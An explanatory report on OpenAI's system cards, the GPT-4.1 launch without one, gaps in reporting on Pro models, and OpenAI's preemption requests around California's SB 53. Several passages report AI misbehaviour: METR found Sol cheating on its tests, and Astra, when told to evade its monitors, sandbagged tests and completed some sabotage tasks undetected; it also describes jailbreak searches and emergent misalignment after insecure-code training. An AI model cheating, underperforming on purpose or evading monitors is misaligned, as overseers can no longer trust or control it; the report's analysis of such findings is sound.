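# OpenAI's system cards, the GPT-4.1 release and OpenAI's position on mandatory disclosure

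## What system cards are and what OpenAI had promised by early 2025

A system card is a report that OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, usually publishes with a new AI model. It describes the safety tests the company ran, the results, and the safeguards it applied. OpenAI first promised the US government reports of this kind in July 2023, after it had published two system cards, for the image generator DALL-E 2 and the language model GPT-4.

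No law required system cards in April 2025, when OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without one. The release started an argument about whether the company had broken its promises, alongside a longer-running one about whether governments should make disclosure mandatory. Both arguments depend on what a card contains and exactly what OpenAI had promised to publish, for which models and when.

### Inside a card

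OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) covers a family of three models: Sol, the most capable, and the cheaper Terra and Luna. It begins by describing the models' training data, which came from the public internet, partners, users and human trainers, but it doesn't name any datasets.

The next tests cover disallowed content, such as hate speech or instructions for crime. OpenAI gives the model deliberately difficult conversations, switches off the outer layers of protection, and scores how often the responses stay within policy. In the launch-day PDF of the card, Sol scored 0.708 on gore, against 0.800 for its predecessor GPT-5.5, and Luna scored 0.585. OpenAI also estimates how often a new model will break policy in ordinary use, by having it rewrite the last reply in past ChatGPT conversations and counting the violations. For Sol, it forecast about 8.6 breaches of the harassment policy per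 100,000 turns.

Jailbreak tests measure whether an adversary can get the model to comply with requests it would normally refuse. OpenAI used over 700,000 GPU hours to search automatically for "universal" jailbreaks, which work across many forbidden requests without redesign. The best one it found let the model solve 10% of the tasks in a hacking benchmark during the first internal campaign, and none after OpenAI added further protections. The UK AI Security Institute, a government testing body, found universal jailbreaks for cyberattack tasks in every round of testing, often within hours, and expected further testing to find similar ones. OpenAI published that finding in its own system card, which is some evidence that the cards are more than marketing.

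The longest part of the card covers severe risks. Its central claim is that all three models are "High" in two areas: cybersecurity, and biology and chemistry. The card then describes the safeguards that go with this rating. OpenAI trains the models to refuse dangerous requests, runs classifiers that can interrupt an answer partway through, watches accounts for suspicious patterns, and reserves the most sensitive capabilities for vetted users. OpenAI reports that its monitors caught 94.8% of the high-risk biology cases and 80.6% of the cybersecurity ones on a hard test set.

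The web version also has a change log, and dated notes in the text mark some of the revisions. A note dated August 3, 2026 adds results from an automated attacker called GPT-Red. Another, about corrected plots, is dated June 27, which suggests that some version of the card existed before its July 9 publication date.

### What "High" means

The rating comes from the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's policy for testing models for severe risks and deciding which safeguards each risk level requires. The *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines "severe harm" as thousands of people killed or badly hurt, or economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars. OpenAI tracks three kinds of capability that could lead to such harm: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement.

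OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* describes two levels of capability: High, which could amplify existing pathways to severe harm, and Critical, which could introduce unprecedented ones. In biology, a model is High if it gives a novice meaningful help in creating a known threat, compared with the tools available in 2021. In cybersecurity, it is High if it removes existing bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, for instance by automating a whole operation against a reasonably well-defended target. OpenAI may release a High model only with safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk. A Critical model needs such safeguards while it is still in development, and the framework requires OpenAI to halt further development until it has specified them.

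The GPT-5.6 card shows how OpenAI gets from scores to a rating. For the High level in biology, it ran four tests of laboratory know-how, each with a threshold usually based on human experts' performance. Sol scored 55.5% on virology troubleshooting, against a threshold of 31%, and 43.5% on repairing published lab protocols, against a threshold of 54%. The models passed three of the four thresholds, and OpenAI treated all the models as High as a precaution. They passed none of the three thresholds for Critical. The Safety Advisory Group, an internal body, reviews such evidence and makes a recommendation, and OpenAI's leadership decides.

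Under the first version of the framework, which OpenAI (2023) issued in December 2023, the company could release only models that scored "medium" or lower. The April 2025 revision dropped the lower levels and allowed the release of High models with safeguards. This was a smaller change than Fortune (2025) suggested when it described the revision as a move away from a promise never to release anything above medium risk. OpenAI had always taken the old score after applying safeguards, so a dangerous model with strong enough protections could have qualified before too. Fortune also pointed to a newer provision that allows OpenAI to adjust its requirements if a rival releases a comparably risky model without comparable safeguards. To do so, OpenAI must publicly acknowledge the adjustment and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's, among other conditions.

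The Critical level was hypothetical until August 2026, when OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra, a model it was preparing for release. Eleven days later, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that OpenAI was revising the framework. By September 1, the company planned to release Astra broadly but give only a limited group of testers access to its full cyber capabilities, according to *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber capabilities* (Fried, 2026).

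### What an outsider can check

A system card lets readers see which tests OpenAI ran, compare the scores with the thresholds, and judge whether the rating follows. Readers can also hold the company to its description of the safeguards and sometimes check its summary of an outside evaluation against the evaluator's own report. The GPT-5.6 card, for example, links to a report by METR, a group that measures how long a task AI systems can complete on their own. METR saw so much cheating by Sol on its tests that it did not consider its measurement robust, and OpenAI says so in the card.

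The scores are harder to check. Several of the biology tests use questions that are kept unpublished so that models can't learn the answers, which also means outsiders can't rerun the tests. A card also can't establish that a model lacks an ability. OpenAI calls its results a "lower bound" because better prompting, further training or longer runs could bring out more. The safeguards section summarizes an internal report and omits details that might help attackers. OpenAI also decides which outside findings to include. In its entry in the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, it wrote that it reports them "where possible and relevant".

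Outside testers' numbers often describe unfinished versions of a model, because the testers need access before the release. SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risk, tested two pre-release versions of Sol and a variant built without the usual refusals. Readers have to trust that the released model behaves much like the tested ones.

### Two meanings of "frontier"

Most promises about safety reports apply to "frontier" models, a term with two meanings. It can mean a model at or near the leading edge of capability, so a model that would have qualified in January may not qualify in June if competitors have released better ones. Some laws instead use it for any model trained with more than a set amount of computing power, a threshold that does not depend on what competitors release.

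The two tests can give different results for the same model, because an efficient model may be very capable without an enormous training run and an expensive one may be mediocre. OpenAI made a related point in 2023, when it explained that it did not call its policy a "responsible scaling policy", the name used elsewhere, because capability can jump without much increase in scale.

Two legal terms also help explain what OpenAI later asked of lawmakers. Federal preemption is when federal law displaces state law on the same matter. Deemed compliance means treating a company as having met one set of rules because it has accepted another.

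### What OpenAI had undertaken to publish

OpenAI made the first of its promises in July 2023, when it and other AI companies accepted a list of voluntary commitments from the Biden administration. The list, the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), included a commitment to publish reports "for all new significant model public releases within scope". The reports were to cover safety evaluations, limitations, societal risks such as bias, and the results of adversarial testing. However, where the commitments mention particular models, they apply only to those "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier". OpenAI's *Moving AI governance forward* reprinted the list, including the scope clause.

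The promise did not cover every release, and its scope depends on the meaning of "current". The clause lists GPT-4, Claude 2 and other models of the time as examples of what a new model would have to exceed. If those examples set a fixed threshold, almost any good model from 2025 would require a report. If the threshold rises with the industry, only a new overall leader would, and a company could release a series of cheaper or slightly weaker models without having to report on any of them. The text allows either reading, but the second seems more natural because a frontier fixed in 2023 would not be "current" for long.

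OpenAI used broader language that October, shortly before the UK's AI Safety Summit. *OpenAI's Approach to Frontier Risk* (OpenAI, 2023) called publishing a system card "for new AI systems that we deploy" a "key part" of the company's approach to accountability. That sentence has no capability threshold, so it supports the argument that every new model should have a card. But it describes a practice and sets no deadline, and it appears in a progress report on the July commitments, which were limited to more powerful models. OpenAI did point out that it had published its cards for DALL-E 3 and GPT-4's vision features before making either available in ChatGPT, which set an example on timing.

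At the Seoul summit in May 2024, OpenAI was one of 16 companies, by the UK government's count, that accepted further commitments. The UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) include public reporting of capabilities and limitations, again for frontier models only. This time the definition includes models that "match or exceed" the most advanced ones, so a model that only equals them counts. The companies may withhold information where disclosure would increase risk, or would reveal commercial secrets to a degree disproportionate to the public benefit. The commitments do not mention system cards by name or set a deadline for reporting after a launch.

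The last statement came on February 7, 2025, ahead of the Paris summit. OpenAI's *An Update on our Voluntary Commitments and Safety Frameworks* (2025) said that the company "regularly publishes system cards for new frontier AI systems". The words "regularly" and "frontier" make this commitment narrower than the October 2023 wording. The cards listed as proof were more varied than the 2025 wording implies, and included those for the video generator Sora and Operator, an agent that uses a web browser.

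If the four statements are taken literally, only the one from October 2023 covered every new system, and it was the least like a promise. The other three applied only to more capable models.

### Disputes over GPT-4o, o1 and deep research

Even when OpenAI published a system card, it did not always do so at launch. It released GPT-4o in May 2024 but published the card in August, according to its Paris update. OpenAI had tested the model before launch and reported in May that more than 70 outside experts had helped assess its risks (OpenAI, 2024), but its public account of the results came later. OpenAI explained in the launch announcement that it was starting with text and images and would cover the model's full range of abilities, including speech, in a forthcoming card. This is a reason to publish a card on speech later, but it does less to explain why people already using the text features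 had to wait about three months for the report.

In December 2024, OpenAI published the system card for o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering. Critics said the card was inaccurate because it contained benchmark results for a different version from the one OpenAI had deployed, as TechCrunch's *OpenAI ships GPT-4.1 without a safety report* later recounted. OpenAI wrote in the card that it had run the severe-risk tests on a near-final version, that later changes were incremental, and that the results still applied. This may well have been true, but readers cannot verify it from the card, which lacks the results for the final version.

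OpenAI launched deep research, a tool that browses the web and writes long reports, on February 2, 2025, for subscribers on its most expensive plan. It published the system card on February 25, as it extended access to cheaper plans. Whether the card was late depends on what counts as a release. OpenAI's Paris update of February 7 had promised a card "before we expand access", and the company more or less kept to that. But OpenAI had published the DALL-E 3 card before anyone could use the model in ChatGPT, and by that standard the deep research card was about three weeks late. TechCrunch reported in April 2025 that the tool had launched the previous month and that the card followed some weeks later, but the launch month is wrong, because the Paris update already mentions the tool.

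## GPT-4.1 and later models released without their own card

On April 14, 2025, OpenAI launched GPT-4.1 and two smaller versions, GPT-4.1 mini and GPT-4.1 nano. It offered them only through its API, which developers use to build models into their own software. All three could take in up to a million tokens (fragments of words), compared with 128,000 for GPT-4o. GPT-4.1 was also much better at programming than GPT-4o. *Introducing GPT-4.1 in the API* reports that it solved 54.6% of the tasks on SWE-bench Verified, where a model has to fix a reported problem in a code repository, while GPT-4o solved 33.2%. OpenAI left out 23 of the 500 tasks because they would not run on its infrastructure. Counting them as failures lowers GPT-4.1's score to 52.1%.

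The launch post included long tables of results on coding, academic knowledge, instruction following, long documents and images, but no results from safety tests. The next day, TechCrunch reported that OpenAI spokesperson Shaokyi Amdo said "GPT-4.1 is not a frontier model" and that OpenAI would therefore not release a separate system card for it.

People were already questioning OpenAI's commitment to safety testing. A week earlier, former OpenAI safety researcher Steven Adler and 11 other ex-employees had filed a proposed brief in Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company, arguing that a for-profit OpenAI might cut corners on safety. The Financial Times had also reported that OpenAI was giving its safety testers less time and fewer resources.

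### Was GPT-4.1 a frontier model?

In OpenAI's launch tables, GPT-4.1 was near the front in coding, a commercially important skill, but well behind in science and mathematics. On SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, it beat every other model that OpenAI listed, including the reasoning models o1 (41.0%) and o3-mini (49.3%), and the company called it "a leading model for coding". But it scored 66.3% on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, against 77.2% for o3-mini, and 48.1% on a mathematics competition where o3-mini reached 87.3%.

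Two days after the launch, OpenAI (2025) published a system card for two stronger reasoning models, o3 and o4-mini. If "frontier" means the most capable models overall, Amdo's description was fair.

It is harder to reconcile with what OpenAI had done for GPT-4.5, a larger and more expensive model. OpenAI's *GPT-4.5 System Card* reports the kinds of refusal tests that readers would have wanted for GPT-4.1. In the GPT-4.1 launch post, OpenAI announced that it would switch off the GPT-4.5 preview in the API that July, because GPT-4.1 offered "improved or similar performance on many key capabilities" at much lower cost. Developers who followed OpenAI's advice would therefore move from a model with a card to one without. OpenAI described GPT-4.5 as an experiment with a large, compute-intensive model, and a company may know less in advance about what such a model can do. That could explain the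 difference, but OpenAI did not give that reason when it declined to publish a card for GPT-4.1.

### OpenAI's fuller defense

OpenAI said at launch that GPT-4.1 would be available only through the API. A month later, on May 14, it added the model to ChatGPT for Plus, Pro and Team subscribers and gave free users GPT-4.1 mini, according to TechCrunch's *OpenAI brings its GPT-4.1 models to ChatGPT* (2025). eWeek's *OpenAI Launches GPT-4.1 in ChatGPT, Responding to Strong User Demand* (2025) reports that OpenAI attributed the change to user requests and planned to add business and education customers within weeks. The lack of a system card now affected the general public as well as developers.

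Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems, gave a more detailed defense on X, quoted in Maginative's *OpenAI Brings GPT-4.1 to ChatGPT*. He argued that GPT-4.1 added no new modalities (such as speech or video) and no new ways of interacting with the model, and did not surpass o3 in intelligence. He also said it built on the safety work for GPT-4o and performed "at parity" with that model on OpenAI's standard safety evaluations.

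For severe risks, the comparison with o3 is the strongest part of this argument. According to OpenAI, its Safety Advisory Group had reviewed o3 and o4-mini and found that neither reached the High level in any of the three areas the company tracks. If o3, the more capable model, was below High, GPT-4.1 very probably was too. Someone looking for help with a biological weapon would also gain little from GPT-4.1 if o3 were available and just as willing to help.

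The revised Preparedness Framework follows similar logic. In CyberScoop's *Outside experts pick up the slack on safety testing*, an OpenAI spokesperson answered a question about the company's policies by pointing to the passage on which releases the framework covers. The framework applies to a new or updated deployment with a "plausible chance of reaching a capability threshold", if the risks are not already addressed by an existing Safeguards Report, which is OpenAI's account of its protections against a given danger. Under this rule, OpenAI can skip the full assessment for a model that is clearly weaker than one it has already found to be below the threshold.

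Using the rule to defend the GPT-4.1 release has two problems. First, OpenAI described o3 as the first launch under the new version of the framework, and o3 came out two days after GPT-4.1. When Amdo made the statement to TechCrunch, outsiders also had no o3 card to compare GPT-4.1 with. Second, the framework deals only with severe harm, while a system card also covers everyday misuse. A low chance of helping with a bioweapon is no reason to leave out results on everyday misuse.

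The spokesperson also referred CyberScoop to the scope clause in OpenAI's July 2023 commitments. GPT-4.1 falls outside that clause if the frontier it refers to advances as the industry does, but OpenAI's broader statement of October 2023 covers it.

### The replies of Adler and Woodside

Adler told TechCrunch that system cards were voluntary, so each company could decide whether and when to publish one. But Adler also called them the industry's main tool for transparency and pointed to OpenAI's past statements to governments about their value. On this view, the problem with the "not frontier" defense is that OpenAI decides which models count as frontier after making a broader promise to the public.

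Adler made a related complaint about the revised framework, which no longer committed OpenAI to some of its earlier testing of fine-tuned models (models trained further for a particular purpose). In a post quoted by CyberScoop, Adler wrote that people could reasonably disagree about whether such tests were necessary, and that it was better to remove a commitment than to keep it and not follow it. But Adler thought OpenAI should have been clearer that it had reduced its commitment. Heidecke's argument about GPT-4.1's capabilities does not address this modest request.

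Thomas Woodside, a co-founder of the policy group Secure AI Project, disagreed with OpenAI more directly. Woodside told TechCrunch that GPT-4.1's better performance made a safety report more important, because a more sophisticated model could pose a higher risk.

Heidecke compared GPT-4.1 with o3, OpenAI's best model at the time, and concluded that it added no new danger. Woodside was concerned with how much it had improved over its predecessor, GPT-4o. Heidecke's comparison seems better for judging catastrophic misuse, because a determined attacker can pick the strongest model available. The comparison with GPT-4o matters more for everyday use, since many businesses were likely to replace it with GPT-4.1 and needed to know whether the new model would behave differently in their products.

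### The Safety Evaluations Hub

On the day GPT-4.1 reached ChatGPT, OpenAI launched its *Safety evaluations hub* (2025), a web page that partly made up for the missing system card. It covers four kinds of test: whether a model refuses disallowed requests, whether it resists jailbreaks, how often it gets facts wrong, and whether it follows the right instructions when those from OpenAI, a developer and a user conflict. GPT-4.1 was among the models on the page, according to Engadget's *OpenAI promises greater transparency on model hallucinations and harmful content*.

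OpenAI presented the Hub as a supplement to system cards. The cards gave safety results at launch, and the company would update the Hub periodically. Updates are useful because a company can change a model after its card comes out, and a single page makes models easier to compare.

For GPT-4.1, though, the Hub was a limited substitute for a card. It appeared a month after developers had begun using the model. OpenAI called the contents a "subset" of its safety results, and none of the four categories covers the dangerous capabilities in the Preparedness Framework. Readers could use the Hub to check part of Heidecke's claim that GPT-4.1 was on par with GPT-4o, but not the claim that it posed no new severe risk.

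### What outside testers found

Others had started testing GPT-4.1 before the Hub opened. SplxAI, a company that tests AI systems by attacking them, had built a financial-advice chatbot on GPT-4o. Its instructions included 11 security rules, including rules against leaking data and producing harmful content. SplxAI then ran the same instructions on GPT-4.1 in over 1,000 simulated cases. GPT-4.1 was three times as likely as GPT-4o to go off topic and allow intentional misuse, according to CyberScoop.

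This may be partly because GPT-4.1 follows instructions more literally. OpenAI had warned developers of this at launch and advised them to be explicit. Dominik Jurinčić, a data scientist at SplxAI, said it is easy to tell the model what to do but very hard to list everything it must not do. Adding OpenAI's recommended wording to the old instructions did not fix the problem and sometimes made it worse. SplxAI got better results when it wrote new instructions from scratch, but this took its team four to five hours.

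The test was somewhat unfair to GPT-4.1, because SplxAI had written the original instructions for GPT-4o. The "three times" figure also gives little indication of how common the failures were. But a business that replaced GPT-4o with GPT-4.1 and kept its old instructions would be in the same position, and Jurinčić expected many to do this. The result is also compatible with Heidecke's claim of parity, because a model can refuse OpenAI's list of forbidden requests as reliably as its predecessor and still follow a customer's rules less reliably.

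In another test, led by the AI researcher Owain Evans, GPT-4.1 received additional training on insecure code and then answered questions on other subjects. AiNews' *Tests Suggest OpenAI's GPT-4.1 Is Less Aligned Than GPT-4o* reported that the retrained model gave misaligned answers, including on gender roles, at a higher rate than GPT-4o. The concern is that narrow training can affect a model's behavior much more widely. The result is useful to developers who retrain models, but it does not show that ordinary users of GPT-4.1 would see such answers.

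In August 2025, OpenAI and its rival Anthropic, which makes Claude, published results from testing each other's models. Both found that reasoning models such as o3, o4-mini and Claude 4 resisted jailbreaks, while general chat models like GPT-4.1 were susceptible to misuse, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI–Anthropic cross-tests expose jailbreak and misuse risks*.

This finding weakens the comparison with o3. A model's danger depends on what it can do and how easily people can misuse it. GPT-4.1 could do less than o3 but was easier to misuse, so o3's card was a poor guide to GPT-4.1's behavior. The finding is less of a problem for the comparison with GPT-4o, another general chat model, which had been public for almost a year when GPT-4.1 came out.

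The three outside tests mostly covered everyday misuse and unreliable behavior, and all three found the kind of weaknesses that would have been worth reporting to developers in April. They do not show that GPT-4.1 could give a novice meaningful help with a biological weapon or automate a major cyberattack, so they do not refute OpenAI's argument about severe risk.

### The Pro models

OpenAI's Pro models are generally existing models that use more computing power for each answer. Typically, such a system works through a problem several times in parallel and then selects or combines the results. A Pro model performs better than the version OpenAI describes in the card, whereas GPT-4.1 was a new model that was weaker than one with a card.

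OpenAI published no separate card for o3-pro. It said o3-pro used the same underlying model as o3 and referred readers to the o3 card. Critics objected that a *system* card should describe the whole system, and that o3-pro's extra computing power had presumably changed the test scores. They argued that OpenAI should say so if it had decided a new assessment was not worth the time.

In the GPT-5 card, OpenAI explained that it did not rerun most of the tests on the Pro version because it considered the standard reasoning model's results "strong proxies". It made an exception for biology, where the standard model was already near the High threshold and more computing power might push it over.

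OpenAI was less explicit in some later cards. The introduction to OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), published on December 11, names GPT-5.2 Instant and GPT-5.2 Thinking but not GPT-5.2 Pro, which the company released the same day. On March 5, 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.4 Thinking and GPT-5.4 Pro but published a card only for GPT-5.4 Thinking.

Critics noticed the missing safety results that month, partly by accident. They had run biology tests on GPT-5.2 Pro when they meant to use the cheaper Thinking version, and the scores were surprisingly high. On questions about scientific figures, GPT-5.2 Pro without tools did about as well as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 with tools. Opus 4.6 came out almost two months after GPT-5.2 Pro, so the critics estimated that for about two months OpenAI had offered the best available system for some sensitive biology tasks without publishing safety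 results for it.

They later corrected their account to say that the practice went back at least to o3-pro and that others had already complained about it. They had also left open what Pro was, but now thought it was probably the Thinking model with extra computing power and software around it. They still recommended that a small independent team test such systems soon after release, though they thought it highly unlikely that GPT-5.4 Pro posed a catastrophic risk, largely because OpenAI's existing safeguards applied to it. OpenAI may have tested the Pro versions privately, but outsiders had no way to tell.

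Seven weeks after the GPT-5.4 release, OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) returned to the approach of the GPT-5 card. OpenAI again called the standard model's results "strong proxies" for Pro, but said it tested Pro separately where the setting could materially affect the risks or the safeguards needed. The results suggest that testing Pro separately was wise. On a test of hands-on laboratory knowledge, GPT-5.5 fell short of the 80% expert baseline when OpenAI excluded refusals, while GPT-5.5 Pro scored 81.67%. On a broader test of biochemistry, GPT-5.5 scored 32.32% and Pro 39.26%. The previous model, GPT-5.4 Thinking, had scored 30.97%, so the Pro setting raised the score about five times as much as the new model did.

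On that test at least, the standard model was not a strong proxy for Pro. The gap did not change OpenAI's safety decision, because OpenAI was already treating GPT-5.5 as High in biology and applying the corresponding safeguards. Pro's gain over GPT-5.4 was also well below the 30-point jump that OpenAI had set as a trigger for further investigation. But a similar gap could matter a great deal for a model just under a threshold, and readers can only judge how close a Pro model is to the threshold if OpenAI publishes its scores.

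### Cards for the GPT-6 series

OpenAI published its next major cards on time. It released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026, and its *Safety overview* (2026), published the same day, linked to the full system card. Two days earlier, OpenAI had confirmed in *Path to Astra* that the model was its first to reach the Critical level in cybersecurity.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) is far more extensive than anything the company published on GPT-4.1. It covers safeguards for Astra's use inside OpenAI and by customers, and includes alignment tests by the UK AI Security Institute and Apollo Research, an outside evaluator. Some findings are unfavorable. OpenAI reported that Astra was better than its predecessor at controlling its written reasoning, which the company monitors for signs of bad behavior. When testers told Astra to evade the monitors, it could deliberately underperform on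 tests and sometimes complete sabotage tasks without being detected.

OpenAI updated the card six days after launch with a fuller explanation of the limits of its alignment tests, and on September 22 it corrected health scores that a misconfigured test had distorted.

GPT-6.2 Astra and the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol followed on November 17, the same date as OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026). OpenAI rated both models Critical in cybersecurity and High in biology and chemistry, and rated Astra High in AI self-improvement too, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026). Within four days, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz had published *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), a long review of the card organized largely by the card's sections. Nobody could write a similar review for GPT-4.1 because it had no card of its own.

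OpenAI also reported on less powerful models and on products built from existing ones. It published a separate card for GPT-5.5 Instant in May 2026. In September it added appendices to the Astra card for GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, and for "dots", always-on agents that run on Astra. It also published a report on an October update to Sol and Luna, and one on GPT-6.1 Terra as an addendum to the Astra card. Under the reasoning OpenAI gave for GPT-4.1, it could have skipped most of these reports. But California's transparency law, SB 53, had been in force since January, so the law may partly explain why OpenAI published them.

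## The 2025 preemption request, the letter to Newsom and SB 53

Before California passed SB 53, OpenAI had opposed SB 1047, a stricter bill by the same state senator, Scott Wiener. SB 1047 would have covered models that took 10^26 computing operations and more than $100 million to train. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's legislative analysis, *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), the earlier bill would have required developers to have safety protocols before training, a way to shut a model down completely, and an outside auditor. It would also have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk. If a model caused death, injury or property damage, a first offense could have cost its developer up to 10% of the computing cost of training.

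OpenAI's *Senate Bill 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), a letter to the senator from chief strategy officer Jason Kwon dated August 21, set out the company's objections to the bill. Kwon supported the aim of safe development but argued that the federal government should regulate frontier models. He wrote that federal agencies had the expertise on biological and nuclear weapons, and that states would compete with them for scarce staff. He also warned that the bill could drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of California. In his view, states could still legislate on subjects such as deepfakes and bias in hiring.

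Wiener replied that OpenAI had not criticized "a single provision of the bill", according to PYMNTS's *California Senator Responds to OpenAI Opposition to AI Bill*. This was mostly fair, because Kwon objected to a state board and the state attorney general enforcing safety protocols but did not argue against the protocols, the audits or the shutdown requirement themselves. That objection applies to any state law on frontier safety, even a mild one.

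Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 for a different reason, objecting that it singled out the largest models regardless of how people used them. He also rejected the view that California had no role, writing in his veto message that a California-only approach "may well be warranted", especially if Congress did not act. He then commissioned an expert report, which appeared in June 2025 and became the basis for SB 53.

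### The offer to Washington

On March 13, 2025, a month before releasing GPT-4.1 without a system card, OpenAI argued for federal rules in response to a White House request for ideas for an AI Action Plan. Chris Lehane (2025), then OpenAI's vice president of global affairs, proposed that companies could volunteer to work with the federal government through a single "front door", perhaps a remade US AI Safety Institute. The government would evaluate models, coordinate technical standards and share classified intelligence about threats. In return, participating companies would receive liability protections, including preemption of state rules on "frontier model security". Lehane gave SB 1047 as an example of such rules.

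Lehane was blunter in an interview that Insurance Journal reported. He said part of the incentive ought to be that "you don't have to go through the state stuff", which he expected to be much worse than the federal process.

It is not entirely clear how much state law OpenAI wanted to displace. In one passage, Lehane offered companies relief from the "781 and counting" AI bills that state legislators had introduced that year. But the specific request for preemption covered only frontier model security and would not have affected the many bills on matters like deepfakes. The narrower request probably better reflects what OpenAI wanted, because it matches what Kwon had written the year before.

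More seriously, the proposal would have removed state requirements without replacing them with federal ones. Participation was to be "purely voluntary", and Meyer (2025) pointed out in *OpenAI points to China as reason why it should escape copyright rules* that the framework would not set rules. A company could have joined and gained protection from state law without any duty to publish a safety report.

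The law professor Oliver Roberts made a reasonable case for preemption in Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI's Preemption Request Highlights State Laws' Downsides* (2025). He warned that companies could face 50 different safety standards and reporting agencies, and that California could in effect set policy for the whole country. He also discussed the option of preempting only state rules on frontier models and letting states regulate uses of AI such as job interviews. For frontier safety, though, states had not yet created such a patchwork of rules. SB 53 later made California the first state with broad safety and transparency requirements for developers of advanced models, according to the National Law Review.

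Lehane acknowledged in a footnote that preemption would need an act of Congress. Congress was soon considering a much broader measure, a 10-year moratorium on state regulation of AI, which Republicans had put into President Trump's tax and spending bill. On July 1, 2025, the Senate voted 99–1 to remove it by adopting an amendment from Senator Marsha Blackburn, as Reuters' *US Senate strikes AI regulation ban from Trump megabill* (2025) reported. Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump's Tax Bill* (2025) named Microsoft and Meta among the companies that had made the moratorium their top priority. The Senate never considered OpenAI's narrower exchange, but the vote left the company without the federal law it needed while SB 53 was moving through the California legislature.

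### The letter to Newsom

Six weeks later, on August 11, Lehane, by then OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, wrote to Newsom with a request that California could grant without Congress. The letter does not name SB 53, but it mentions requirements "being contemplated in California", and critics took the bill to be its target.

In *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance*, Lehane (2025) asked California to treat frontier developers as meeting the state's requirements if they "sign onto a parallel regulatory framework" such as the EU Code of Practice or enter a "safety-oriented agreement" with a federal agency. The obvious agency was CAISI, the renamed AI Safety Institute. OpenAI had just announced that it would sign the Code and had already agreed to let CAISI evaluate its models' national security capabilities, so it stood to qualify both ways.

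Lehane called this "harmonizing" and "aligning" California's rules with other standards. But a state can align its rules with the Code by using the same definitions or accepting the same paperwork, and still enforce its own law. Lehane proposed that California consider its law satisfied if a developer had signed the Code. Read literally, this would let a company sign the Code, break it, and remain compliant in California. Lehane may not have intended this, since a letter is not a draft statute, but OpenAI (2025) also made signing the test in the post that accompanied the letter's publication on August 12.

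Lehane's second argument was that federal and European bodies can carry out reviews "that a state simply cannot do", including tests that need sensitive information and national security expertise. This is a good reason for California not to run its own tests for bioweapons risk. But SB 53 required developers to publish what they had done, rather than requiring the state to test models, and California can check whether a company has posted a report without classified information.

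The letter also urged California to exempt small developers from rules that larger companies could more easily bear. Lehane warned against a "CEQA for AI innovation", a reference to the California Environmental Quality Act, which OpenAI blamed for making housing much harder to build. Some critics read this passage as a veiled threat that OpenAI would leave the state. The text doesn't support that reading, because the sentence about a liability regime pushing companies out of California is about startups. The critics had a stronger argument that the complaint did not apply to the bill, which already had a revenue threshold of $100 million and did not require the state to approve each model.

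Finally, Lehane argued that Chinese companies would probably ignore state laws and would benefit if inconsistent rules slowed their American rivals. How much this matters depends on how much the rules would slow American companies. Fifty conflicting safety regimes could be a serious handicap, but one public report is a small burden for a company that already writes system cards, and a smaller one than the EU Code, which OpenAI was willing to accept.

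### The critics' case

The most detailed published reply was *The Safe Harbor Trap*, by the Substack writer nomadsvagabonds. The writer correctly argued that Lehane's letter used the word harmonization for what was really "substitution", in which accepting one framework cancels the obligations of another.

The essay is less reliable on the letter's wording, and several passages it presents as quotations do not appear in the letter OpenAI published. In one, Lehane asks California to recognize "compliance" with outside frameworks. OpenAI actually asked the state to recognize a signature on those frameworks, so the misquotation makes the company's position look more moderate than it was.

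Critics also attacked the federal route. OpenAI could leave its voluntary agreement with CAISI. CAISI is not a regulator, so it could not force OpenAI to act on a worrying result, and critics put its technical staff at about a dozen. nomadsvagabonds added that its evaluations focus on national security and may never become public. CAISI's tests may well find dangers that a company's own staff would miss, but a company's agreement to take part in them does not give the public a right to a report.

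The essay also questioned OpenAI's sincerity because the company called for national rules without saying what they should be. In his 2024 letter, Kwon had endorsed a federal bill that would give the AI Safety Institute the backing of Congress. But that bill concerned a testing body, and the March 2025 submission proposed only voluntary cooperation, so the criticism was fair at the time on mandatory disclosure. OpenAI's position later changed. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* that by August 2026 the company was asking California for more regulation.

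### The Code, CAISI and SB 53 compared

Lehane wrote that the EU Code already had requirements similar to many that California was considering. Latham & Watkins' *EU AI Act* (2025) explains that the Code is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The Act is binding, so a developer that does not sign the Code must show compliance another way. According to the European Commission, the Code's safety and security chapter applies only to the few developers of the most advanced models.

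Under that chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), a developer writes a Model Report before putting a general-purpose AI (GPAI) model on the market. The report must justify why the model's risks are acceptable and state the conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. It must include all test results relevant to understanding the most serious risks, with at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test. It must also include any available reports from outside evaluators, subject to confidentiality.

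The EU's AI Office receives this report by the time the model goes on sale, unredacted except where national security laws require redactions. The office can allow a delay of up to 15 business days if the developer sends an interim version. For its most capable models, the developer must normally provide an update at least every six months.

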